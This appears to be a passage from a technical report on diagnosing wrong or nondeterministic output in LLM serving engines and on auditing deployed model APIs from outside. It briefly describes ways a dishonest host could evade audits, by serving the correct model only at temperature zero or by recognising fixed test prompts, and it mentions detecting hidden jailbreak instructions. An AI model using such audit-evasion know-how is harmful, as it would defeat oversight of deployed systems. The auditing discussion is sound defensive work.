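Besides the inventory entries described earlier, the record should contain the exact tokens that reached the model, how much of the prompt came from a cache, and the number and lengths of the other requests in the batch. It should also name the kernels that ran, because an engine often has several kernels for the same operation, chooses one when it loads the model, and records the choice only in its debugging log (Chen, 2026, *The Integer Alibi*).

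Privacy rules may prevent an engineer from seeing the other users' requests in a batch, but the text of those requests usually doesn't matter, so the engineer can substitute dummy prompts of the same lengths. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), changing the words of the other requests never changed the result for the first one. The text can matter with some 8-bit formats, which Xin and colleagues note scale numbers by a factor computed from the whole batch. It could also matter if a bug mixes up requests.

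The engineer should repeat the run several times before changing anything, because even a request run alone can give different results each time. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100, alone and with greedy decoding, and got different texts. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates. The variation stopped when they disabled the attention routine in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports the same cause on another NVIDIA chip. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help there, but disabling the routine made repeated runs identical without slowing them down.

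### Ruling out the prompt and the decoding settings

AWS Neuron's *Debugging accuracy issues*, a guide for Amazon's AI chips, recommends switching to greedy decoding and shortening the failing case as far as possible. If the failure disappears under greedy decoding, the likely cause is the sampling settings or code. The engineer should then check that both configurations receive identical tokens, since a different tokenizer version can look like a fault in the model.

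The position of the first generated token that differs is another clue. If it is the very first token, the guide suggests checking how the engine loads the weights and processes the prompt. If it is a later token, the guide suggests checking the steps that generate text from stored computation. This rule is only approximate, because a small error in processing the prompt may have no visible effect until two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

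The top token's lead over the runner-up helps to separate rounding from larger faults. Chen tested this on 16,384 positions where two kernels could disagree. In pairs made up of one position where the top token changed and one where it did not, the changed position had the smaller lead about 94% of the time.

### Searching eight settings

Suppose the failing configuration has the eight settings from the covering array switched on: batching, prefix caching, compilation, 8-bit weights, approximate top-k, image compression, two GPUs and a repetition penalty. The request succeeds when all eight are off. If a single setting causes the failure, an engineer can find it in three runs by halving the list of candidates each time, whereas testing the settings one by one could take seven.

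Halving also works for software versions. If a failure began somewhere in 1,000 code changes, about ten tests will find the change that introduced it.

Now suppose the failure needs two settings. The cache stores a heavily compressed version of an image and wrongly reuses it when the model should receive more of the image. The request therefore fails only if prefix caching and image compression are both on. An engineer who keeps only some of the suspects on, and everything else off, will go wrong:

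- With only settings 5 to 8 on, the request succeeds, so the engineer suspects 1 to 4.
- With only 1 and 2 on, it succeeds, so the engineer suspects 3 and 4.
- With only 3 on, it succeeds, so the engineer blames setting 4, the 8-bit weights, which have nothing to do with the failure.

One more run, with only the 8-bit weights on, would also succeed, which would reveal the mistake. Turning on each setting by itself would be no better, since all eight runs would succeed.

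It is safer to start from the failing configuration and switch suspects off while leaving the rest on.

| Run | Settings on | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Succeeds | The failure needs something from 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Succeeds | It needs 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | It needs 2, and not 1 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | It does not need 3 or 4 |
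| 5 | 2, 7, 8 | Succeeds | It needs 5 or 6 |
| 6 | 2, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | It needs 6, and not 5 |
| 7 | 2, 6 | Fails | 2 and 6 are enough |

An engineer who stops after run 3 will blame prefix caching alone, because only runs 4 to 7 reveal that compression is also involved. Switching off either setting removes the symptom, but the proper repair is to make the cache record how much the engine compressed each image.

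The search also depends on a clear result at each step. If the fault causes only 30% of runs to fail, ten runs in a row will still succeed 2.8% of the time. One wrong result sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction, so an intermittent failure needs many runs at each step.

### Why switching off an optimisation proves little

If a failure stops when prefix caching is off, the cache may be defective. But switching it off changes other things too:

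- The engine now processes the whole prompt again, and the different rounding can decide a near-tie even if the cache works perfectly.
- The extra work changes the timing, and with it which requests share a batch. If two operations have to finish in a certain order and nothing enforces it, a delay can hide the mistake.
- The engine places data at different addresses in memory. A kernel that wrongly reads past the end of its data may now find harmless zeros there instead of numbers left by another request.

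Some switches change several things by design. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the engine's batch-invariant mode replaces kernels, restricts how GPUs combine their results and, for some models on recent NVIDIA GPUs, runs without PyTorch's compiler. For chips called NPUs, vLLM's example command also turns off prefix caching. This mode stopped all 22 refusal flips in Kadadekar's experiment, but it may have changed more than the kernels, depending on the version of vLLM.

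An engineer can rule out coincidence by switching the setting back on and checking whether the failure returns, but this doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, the engineer has to change only the suspected operation. Chen did this by replacing one kernel in vLLM with another that performs the same 8-bit multiplication. On the smaller of two models, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, but the two kernels produced different texts for all 64 prompts in the largest test.

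Both kernels multiply integers and add the products, which is exact as long as the total fits in 32 bits. They then multiply the total by two scaling factors and round the result to bf16. Since the integer sums could not differ, Chen suspected the scaling. On identical inputs, the kernels' results never differed by more than one bf16 step.

To test the explanation, Chen rounded the weights' scaling factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. The kernels then agreed exactly in all 196 layers tested in the smaller model and all 252 in the larger one. Complete texts also matched in all 8 cases of one test and all 16 of another. This is much better evidence than swapping kernels, because it removed only the suspected source of the difference and kept both kernels.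 Chen does not recommend the rounding as a repair, since it also alters the model.

The cuDNN cases are less conclusive. Disabling the attention routine shows that the variation depends on it, but Qi and colleagues note that finding the mechanism inside the routine would take evidence from the kernel itself.

### Comparing values layer by layer

Once the engineer has narrowed the possible causes to one or two settings, they can record the output of every layer in both configurations and look for where the outputs diverge. Wang and colleagues do this only for the computation that produces the first new token, because after that the two runs may be continuing different texts. If the failure begins later, the engineer can give both configurations the same text up to where it begins.

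A large difference in a layer's output doesn't mean the layer caused it. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which compares a model's training and inference engines, describes a way to check. The engineer saves the input that the layer received in one engine and feeds it to that layer in both.

Suppose the outputs of layer 12 differ by 0.40 between the two configurations, but its inputs already differed by 0.35. If the outputs differ by only 0.001 when the inputs are identical, the layer mostly passed on an earlier error. If they still differ by 0.38, the error arises inside layer 12, and the engineer can repeat the test on the smaller steps within it. After each correction, the engineer has to rerun the whole model in case another fault remains.

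With image compression, the two configurations have different numbers of tokens after the compressor, so their layers can't be compared token by token. The engineer should first check which tokens the compressor discarded.

### Ekka

Gu and colleagues built Ekka to automate this comparison between engines. The Gemma 3 fault in vLLM mentioned earlier was one of the bugs that motivated it. Gemma 3 uses sliding-window attention in five of every six layers, which means a token in those layers can draw only on a limited number of recent tokens. vLLM mistakenly applied this limit to every layer.

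In an example from Gu and colleagues' summary of the project, the model had to total a $29 sandwich order. The faulty version correctly calculated $15 for sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and eventually answered $100. Nothing in this answer suggests a problem with attention, and developers needed three months to find the cause.

Ekka starts by matching the components of the two engines, which is difficult because their code is organised differently. Hugging Face's transformers library computes three inputs to attention (the query, key and value) in separate modules, while vLLM computes them in one. Components with the same name can also do different things. Both engines have a RotaryEmbedding component, used to encode token positions, but in one it only calculates the rotation angles and in the other it also applies them. A language model reads the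 code to find the matches, and a separate check ensures that every component has either a match or a stated reason for having none.

The language model then writes short programs that convert the recorded values to the same format. In one case, it has to join lists of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers from the reference to match a single list of 2,048 in vLLM.

Finally, Ekka calculates the error ratio, which is the served result's distance from the full-precision reference divided by the low-precision reference's distance from the full-precision reference. Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

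Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and the full-precision reference gives (1.000, 2.000). The low-precision reference gives (1.003, 1.996), so its distance from full precision is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. If the served engine gives (0.996, 2.003), its distance is also 0.005 and the ratio of the two distances is 1, which rounding can explain. If the engine gives (1.030, 2.040), its distance is 0.05 and the ratio is 10.

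Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. In nine comparisons of working engines, at least 99% of components had a ratio of 1.41 or less. In nine reproduced bugs, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to about 1,094, and it was 17 for the Gemma 3 fault.

Because errors carry over into later components, Ekka looks for the first component from which the ratio stays high. In the sequence 0.9, 1.1, 6.0, 1.0, 17, 15, 16, the 6.0 is probably a mistake in matching the values, since the next ratio is normal. The component with a ratio of 17 is the main suspect.

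### How well Ekka works

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs with known causes. Each attempt listed up to three possible faulty components and counted as correct if the actual one was among them. The first-attempt success rate was 80%. With five attempts, Ekka found the cause of 15 of the 17 bugs (88%). Language model fees averaged about $30 per bug.

On nine of the bugs, Ekka's first-attempt success rate was 84%, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents that had the bug report, the code and a script to reproduce the failure. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so general agents may do better now. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Ekka still found the Gemma 3 fault in all five attempts, while one of the general agents found it once and the other never found it.

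Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open at the time, and the engines' developers confirmed all four:

- Gemma 3 did not receive the token that marks the beginning of a text.
- A speech recognition model, Whisper, gave wrong output because of the way vLLM recorded GPU operations for replay.
- A kernel made Qwen 2's output in SGLang differ from the reference.
- Qwen Image drew garbled text because of a wrong rescaling step.

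The Qwen 2 bug is also one of the 17 in the main test, so these four are not entirely separate evidence.

The 80% applies to bugs in a model's code or kernels that the researchers could reproduce. Of the 70 resolved bugs in their survey, 36 were in model code or kernels. The test included only 12 of those, along with five newer ones. The other 24 needed hardware the team lacked, unsupported features, old software versions or very particular conditions.

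Ekka needs a correct reference and a difference that recurs reliably. Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for faults in scheduling or in handling simultaneous requests, which cause many of the failures that appear only under load. Ekka identifies the faulty component, but an engineer still has to find the faulty line.

### What causes wrong output

The survey behind Ekka collected 90 reports, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang, and based its statistics on the 70 that were resolved. The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues covered bugs of every kind in five engines, including vLLM but not SGLang.

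| | Gu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs analysed | 70 cases of degraded output | 929 bugs of all kinds |
| Most common symptom | Lower benchmark accuracy (43.8%) | Crash (65%) |
| Main causes | General engine code (30.6%), code for a particular model (25.5%), kernels (24.5%), numerical precision (19.4%) | Faulty functions (41%), hardware and software environment (29%), configuration (23%) |

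The studies disagree less than the table suggests, because they sampled different things. Only 13% of the bugs in the larger study produced unexpected output. Liu and colleagues also found that environment problems, such as incompatible versions or hardware, make up 35% of the causes of crashes but only 10% of the causes of unexpected output. Faulty functions make up 61% of the causes of unexpected output. Reinstalling software is therefore a reasonable first response to a crash, but it is less likely to fix a wrong answer.

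Both sets of statistics leave out unresolved reports, so they probably undercount the faults that are hardest to trace. They also count bugs rather than affected users, and one common bug can do more harm than many rare ones.

The developers in Gu and colleagues' survey mostly worked in the order described above. In more than 60% of the cases they switched settings on and off, and in more than 60% they wrote a minimal example that reproduced the bug. In about half of the cases they compared the engine with another.

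### Choosing a repair

Disabling the optimisation is often the best immediate response, because it protects users while engineers look for the cause. Doing so may have little downside, as with the cuDNN routine, or it may make the service too expensive to run. It can also leave the underlying fault in place, as Anthropic's workaround for dropped tokens did.

If the cause is a mistake in the code, correcting it is the better long-term repair. If the cause is rounding in a few layers, the engineer may be able to run only those layers at higher precision. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes this approach, in which the engineer selects the layers where the difference between two configurations grows most.

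A deterministic mode, such as vLLM's batch-invariant mode (still in beta), removes failures that come and go with load, but a kernel that computes the wrong thing will then do so every time. The mode also helps with diagnosis, because a failure that repeats exactly is much easier to trace.

The table shows how long a deterministic method takes relative to standard settings, where 1 means no slowdown. The last column gives the result for each group's own faster method.

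| Test | Engine's built-in mode | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, September 2025: SGLang, average of several workloads | 1.3 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026: vLLM, one generation step for 32 requests | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Qi and colleagues, November 2026: vLLM, four requests at a time | 2.2 to 2.5 | 1.05 to 1.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026: SGLang, 8-billion-weight model | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.04 to 1.05 |

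These tests used different models, hardware and workloads, so the rows do not show a trend. The built-in modes clearly add a lot of overhead, and the faster methods have limitations. Zhao and colleagues' padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. With only one active request and more than 64 places in the batch, their method was slower than vLLM's own mode. Qi and colleagues guarantee identical answers only for one batch size and have not yet combined their method with prefix caching. Xin and colleagues tune their method to the expected traffic, and running it with settings tuned for different traffic took up to 4.2 times as long as with the right ones.

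A company that writes its own kernels may be able to avoid most of the slowdown from batch invariance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels built for both training and inference and reports "minimal performance overhead".

**Accepting the failure and monitoring it** is reasonable when the cause is a near-tie, the flips go both ways and a wrong answer does little harm. According to the AWS guide, there may be no problem to fix if only a few tokens differ and overall quality is acceptable. That standard works for the wording of a summary, but for refusals of dangerous requests, the engineer should look at the individual verdicts before accepting the failure.

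### Confirming that the repair works

To confirm a repair, the engineer first reruns the request that failed, in the same configuration and with the same batch and cache conditions. If the failure was intermittent, one success doesn't show that the repair worked. By the rule of three, if the failure used to occur in 5% of runs, the engineer needs about 60 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 5%.

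The AWS guide then recommends trying five to ten other prompts that used to differ, followed by a standard benchmark. A paired test of the service before and after the repair also shows whether the repair has made any correct answers wrong. The team should run this test in every served configuration, including those that never had the fault, because they may share the changed code. In the invented service, a repair to the cache on the main servers could break the overflow servers, which use 8-bit storage.

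If engineers added a workaround during the investigation, they should remove it and repeat these tests. Otherwise they can't tell whether the repair works or the workaround is still hiding the fault.

Finally, the engineer should turn the failing case into a regression test that runs automatically whenever the software changes. The engineer should first check that the test fails on the unrepaired version, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of bugs in vLLM and the transformers library, which found that most had escaped the existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate.

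A good regression test covers the conditions around the failure as well as the prompt. For batching-related faults, a good example is the test by Xin and colleagues, who run a request in one batch, run it again under 26 sets of conditions, and compare the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens.

- Two runs repeat the same batch.
- Fourteen change the other requests.
- Four move the request to a different place in the batch.
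- Six change how much of the prompt comes from the cache.

With standard settings in SGLang, Llama 3.1 70B gave different results in 9 of the 26 tests, while the paper's own method and SGLang's deterministic mode passed all 26. Comparing probabilities can reveal a change before it affects any words.

A regression test should require an exact match only if the service is supposed to be deterministic. On an ordinary service, harmless rounding differences would make such a test fail constantly, so the test should instead check the verdict on the original request and a few dozen similar ones, and raise an alarm when the number of failures exceeds the noise floor. The test also has to run on the servers that users reach, under realistic load.

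## Auditing a deployed service from outside and over time

Customers, researchers and regulators usually have to audit a service by sending prompts through its API and studying the answers, because they can't read the provider's settings or switch off its cache. If the model's weights are public, they can also run the model themselves and compare the answers.

### Labels that come with an answer

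APIs commonly return a model name with each answer, and some add a system fingerprint, a code that the provider assigns to the setup that produced the answer. The auditor should repeat earlier tests if either changes, but unchanged values don't independently confirm that the configuration is the same, because the provider supplies both. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine model developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. It found that no developer offered a public way to check that an answer came from the same weights, standing instructions and safety filters used in the developer's published safety tests.

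A provider can also change the model behind a name. Users could call "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, during which DeepSeek put out ten releases under that name. Five of the nine developers document a way to request an exact version. Requesting one keeps the weights the same, but the provider can still change the hardware, batching or caches.

### Comparing text with the reference weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can check whether the API's answers appear to come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind. They used 25 prompts and sampled about ten answers to each from both the API and the reference model, at temperature 1. The test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token.

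Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions, two API answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at 10. The test statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6, whereas two identical models should give a value near zero. A permutation test shuffles answers between the two sets to check whether 6 could be due to chance.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models but was much weaker at distinguishing fp16 from fp32. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 Llama endpoints, each one model at one provider, and accepted either format as correct. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would. A failure does not show that the answers are worse, since the measured distance explained only about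 39% of the variation in coding accuracy differences.

A provider can make detection harder by changing the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this case. The test sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference weights. It then ranks the API's answer among the 100 by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, but some ranks become more common if the provider uses a different version.

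The table shows each test's detection rate, averaged over shares of altered requests from 0% to 100%. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05.

| Change to the service | Gao and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 8 bits | 0.04 | 0.05 |
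| Llama 3.2 3B in 8 bits | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 0.75–0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

Both tests are poor at detecting 8-bit versions of these small models, and they rarely distinguished one type of GPU from another. This avoids false alarms, but the tests would also miss most failures caused by rounding. Larger models may be easier to check. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier based on letter sequences separated 8-bit from 16-bit output almost perfectly for Llama 3 70B, but did no better than guessing for the 8B version.

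Small formatting differences can distort a text comparison. One host left out the space at the start of each answer, and the earlier test flagged that host every time. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

Benchmark scores are a less sensitive check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that auditors can rarely run enough repetitions to detect quantization. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on the temperature.

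### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities over time. Averaging is necessary because rounding makes the values fluctuate between identical requests.

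The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues and $332 for a 100-question benchmark. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They compared each set of 24 readings with the previous 24, and counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

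An alarm could mean new weights, a new kernel or a different GPU, and it does not show whether the answers got worse. The method also misses faults that affect only long answers or old sessions. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a set of 24 readings has only an 18% chance of including any from that server, and a single faulty reading would barely change the average.

### Near-ties as detectors

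An auditor can also use near-ties between tokens to detect changes when the API returns only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those whose first word varied. On these prompts, the top tokens are so nearly tied that almost any change to the model tends to make it return the same one every time.

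In tests on nine open models, hourly checks with five such prompts, each sent three times, scored 0.9 at detecting small changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These checks would cost about $2.20 a year. A version of the 2024 test would cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, suppose the model is equally likely to answer each of the five prompts with either of two tokens. Three answers to one prompt then agree by chance with probability 2 × (½)³ = ¼. If the alarm requires agreement on all five prompts, its false-alarm rate is (¼)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An auditor who checks every hour would get eight or nine false alarms a year. If a second check must also meet this condition, the rate falls to about one in 120 years.

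This assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful because batch size can determine which token the model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. When traffic is low, every request may run alone and get the same token. The researchers therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found eight such changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints. One matched a notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

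### Recomputing the answers

A stricter check tests whether the reference would have chosen each token in the API's answer. This is possible even with random sampling if the auditor knows the seed, the number the engine uses to generate its random choices. Many engines sample by adding a random amount to each logit and picking the token with the highest total, so an auditor with the same seed can add the same amounts to the reference's logits.

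Suppose the auditor's logits for tokens A and B are 5.0 and 4.6, and the random amounts added to them at temperature 1 are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the engine should choose B. If the provider's answer contains A, the gap is 0.2. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a wrong setting causes more frequent or larger gaps.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the correct settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. An 8-bit attention cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With the tolerance widened to accept two types of GPU, the standard version of the check could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on this model. An auditor who accepts many configurations as correct will therefore miss some small faults.

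At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, the researchers checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by using the correct model only at temperature zero.

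### Developers' tests of third-party hosts

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to test hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 Thinking model, users reported strange benchmark scores. The company traced many of them to wrong decoding settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It then published a set of tests for hosts, each aimed at particular faults:

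- A preliminary test checks that the host enforces the right decoding settings.
- A five-minute test of reading text in images finds basic faults in image handling.
- A more varied image test checks how the host prepares images for the model.
- Competition maths problems require long answers, which can reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers hide.
- A tool-call test checks whether the model calls external programs at the right times and in the right format.
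- Programming tasks test the model as an agent. This is the only test the company has not released.

The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that in an earlier version of the tool-call test, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 calls in 4,000 requests, none with a format error. The same model performed so badly when first run in vLLM that the engineer called it broken.

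These tests measure mistakes that users would notice, but they can miss rare failures, and a host can prepare for a public test. *Token Arena* (2026) instead compares each host's token probabilities with those of the developer's own API on 1,024 fixed prompts. It gives each host a fidelity score out of 100 and labels hosts that score below 95 as quantized or modified. It does not penalise hosts that disclose their quantization in the product name. However, the developer's API, like any reference, can be faulty.

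### Why one audit is not enough

Like a provider's own tests, an audit covers only the configurations that its requests reach. A server that handles 0.8% of requests would produce about two of 250 answers, too few for any of the text comparisons to detect a problem. An audit run at night may miss the heavier image compression used during busy hours, and an audit that used only single questions would have missed the Claude Code caching bug.

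The service can also change after the audit. The log probability study found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and the near-tie study found eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The studies covered different endpoints and used different alarms, so neither rate is typical of all services. Both are high enough that an auditor should not rely on last year's results.

### A monitoring schedule

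An outside auditor could combine three kinds of check.

| Check | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie prompts or token probabilities | Every hour, from each region | Notice that something changed |
| 100 fixed prompts with scored answers | Every week, in each of 24 conditions | Find out whether answers got worse |
| Comparison with reference weights, if public | Every month and after each alarm | Narrow down the cause |

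The 24 conditions combine two regions, four times of day and three kinds of session: a new conversation, a long one, and a long one resumed after more than an hour. One of the four times should fall in the busiest part of the day. An outsider can't see the load directly, but a longer wait for the first token is a rough sign of heavier load.

Suppose normal variation makes 1% of the scored answers fail. A set of 100 would have one failure on average, and five or more about 0.34% of the time. If five or more failures trigger an alarm, the 1,248 sets in a year would cause about four false alarms. If the auditor repeats each suspicious set under the same conditions and raises an alarm only when five or more answers fail again, false alarms would drop to about one in 70 years.

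If a fault raises the failure rate in one condition to 10%, this two-step alarm has a 95% chance of catching it in the first week. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is about 3%. The auditor should also add up failures over several weeks to detect smaller increases. For dangerous requests, a person should read every new failure, whether or not it triggers an alarm.

The calculation treats failures as independent, but the same unstable prompts may fail together. The auditor can measure how much the count varies over a few weeks of trial runs, then adjust the threshold. If the service caches the fixed prompts, later runs test only the cached path, so the auditor should put a different opening line in front of half of them. A provider could also learn to recognise the prompts, so it helps to keep some secret and replace a few each month.

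At GPT-4.1 prices, the weekly test would cost about $110, assuming 500-token answers and 20,000 tokens of history in each long conversation. Most of that cost is for the history, so an auditor trying to save money might be tempted to leave it out.

### What safety reports and EU rules cover

Developers publish safety results in system cards or model cards. To apply those results to a live service, a reader needs to know which weights and configuration the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall compared the cards with the model names in each developer's API. Newer models have since succeeded the three below.

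- **OpenAI's GPT-5 card** names the tested models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not say which of them produced the results.
- **Google's Gemini 3 Pro card** also uses a general model name.
- **Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card** states that evaluations ran on the final released version. Some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

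Taking the highest score is a cautious way to estimate what a model could do, but that score doesn't describe the version users receive. Even an exact version name identifies only the weights, so readers can't tell from it whether the tests used the live service's precision, batching and caches.

A model can also behave differently on another company's platform. Microsoft's Azure service adds a default content filter that OpenAI's API lacks. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of individual models. Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later request exactly the same one. Together AI and Replicate show that more disclosure is practical.

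The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI require developers to document their models, monitor them after release and report updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these rules seldom define how large a change must be before the developer has to disclose it or repeat evaluations. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Switching a cache from 16 to 8 bits involves no training, so it would not cross such a threshold.

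Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A large change in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to certain components would require a logged disclosure. Their list of components includes routing, tokenizers and system prompts. It omits batching, caching and kernels, so a change to one of these would require action only if it caused enough drift.

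Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for audits done in good faith. Until such protection exists, an auditor should get written permission to test the service and publish the results.

### Evidence to request, and the providers' case

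With the provider's cooperation, an auditor can learn much more than outputs reveal. The auditor should request:

- the inventory of served configurations, with each one's share of traffic and the dates it was in use
- the exact weights and configuration behind each published safety result, and whether the test requests went through the live service's routing
- paired results for each served configuration, prompt by prompt, with the noise floor
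- a dated log of configuration changes, including those that left the model name unchanged
- reports of past failures, with the tests that now check for them
- for a random sample of requests, the tokens, seed, server, batch size and amount of cached text

According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, an auditor with the weights can require a recomputation to match the provider's results exactly if the provider reports the batch size along with its fixed hardware and software settings.

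Providers can object that they change their systems often (Nebius told researchers that it does so regularly) and that every reporting rule adds work and delays improvements. Random sampling limits the work, because the number of checks depends on the fault rate the auditor wants to rule out, not on the amount of traffic. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen requests show no fault, the auditor can rule out a fault rate above 1%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines random selection with computations that an auditor can verify.

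Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Details of kernels and hardware can help competitors, and an attacker who knows the precision can search for prompts that fail only at that precision. Chauvin and colleagues cite studies that used token probabilities to recover part of a commercial model, which is a legitimate reason to withhold the probabilities from the public. A provider could still show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. When the weights are secret, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning parts of the computation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that keeps the weights hidden from the client.

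An auditor needs the full prompt to recompute an answer, and in real conversations that prompt may be private. The auditor can avoid this problem by writing their own prompts, but invented conversations may not resemble the long, interrupted sessions in which some failures occur. To test real sessions, the provider could ask users for permission to share a conversation, or run the comparison itself and give the auditor only the verdicts and configuration records. If the provider runs the comparison, the auditor has to trust its scoring, but could check it by including some prompts with known answers.
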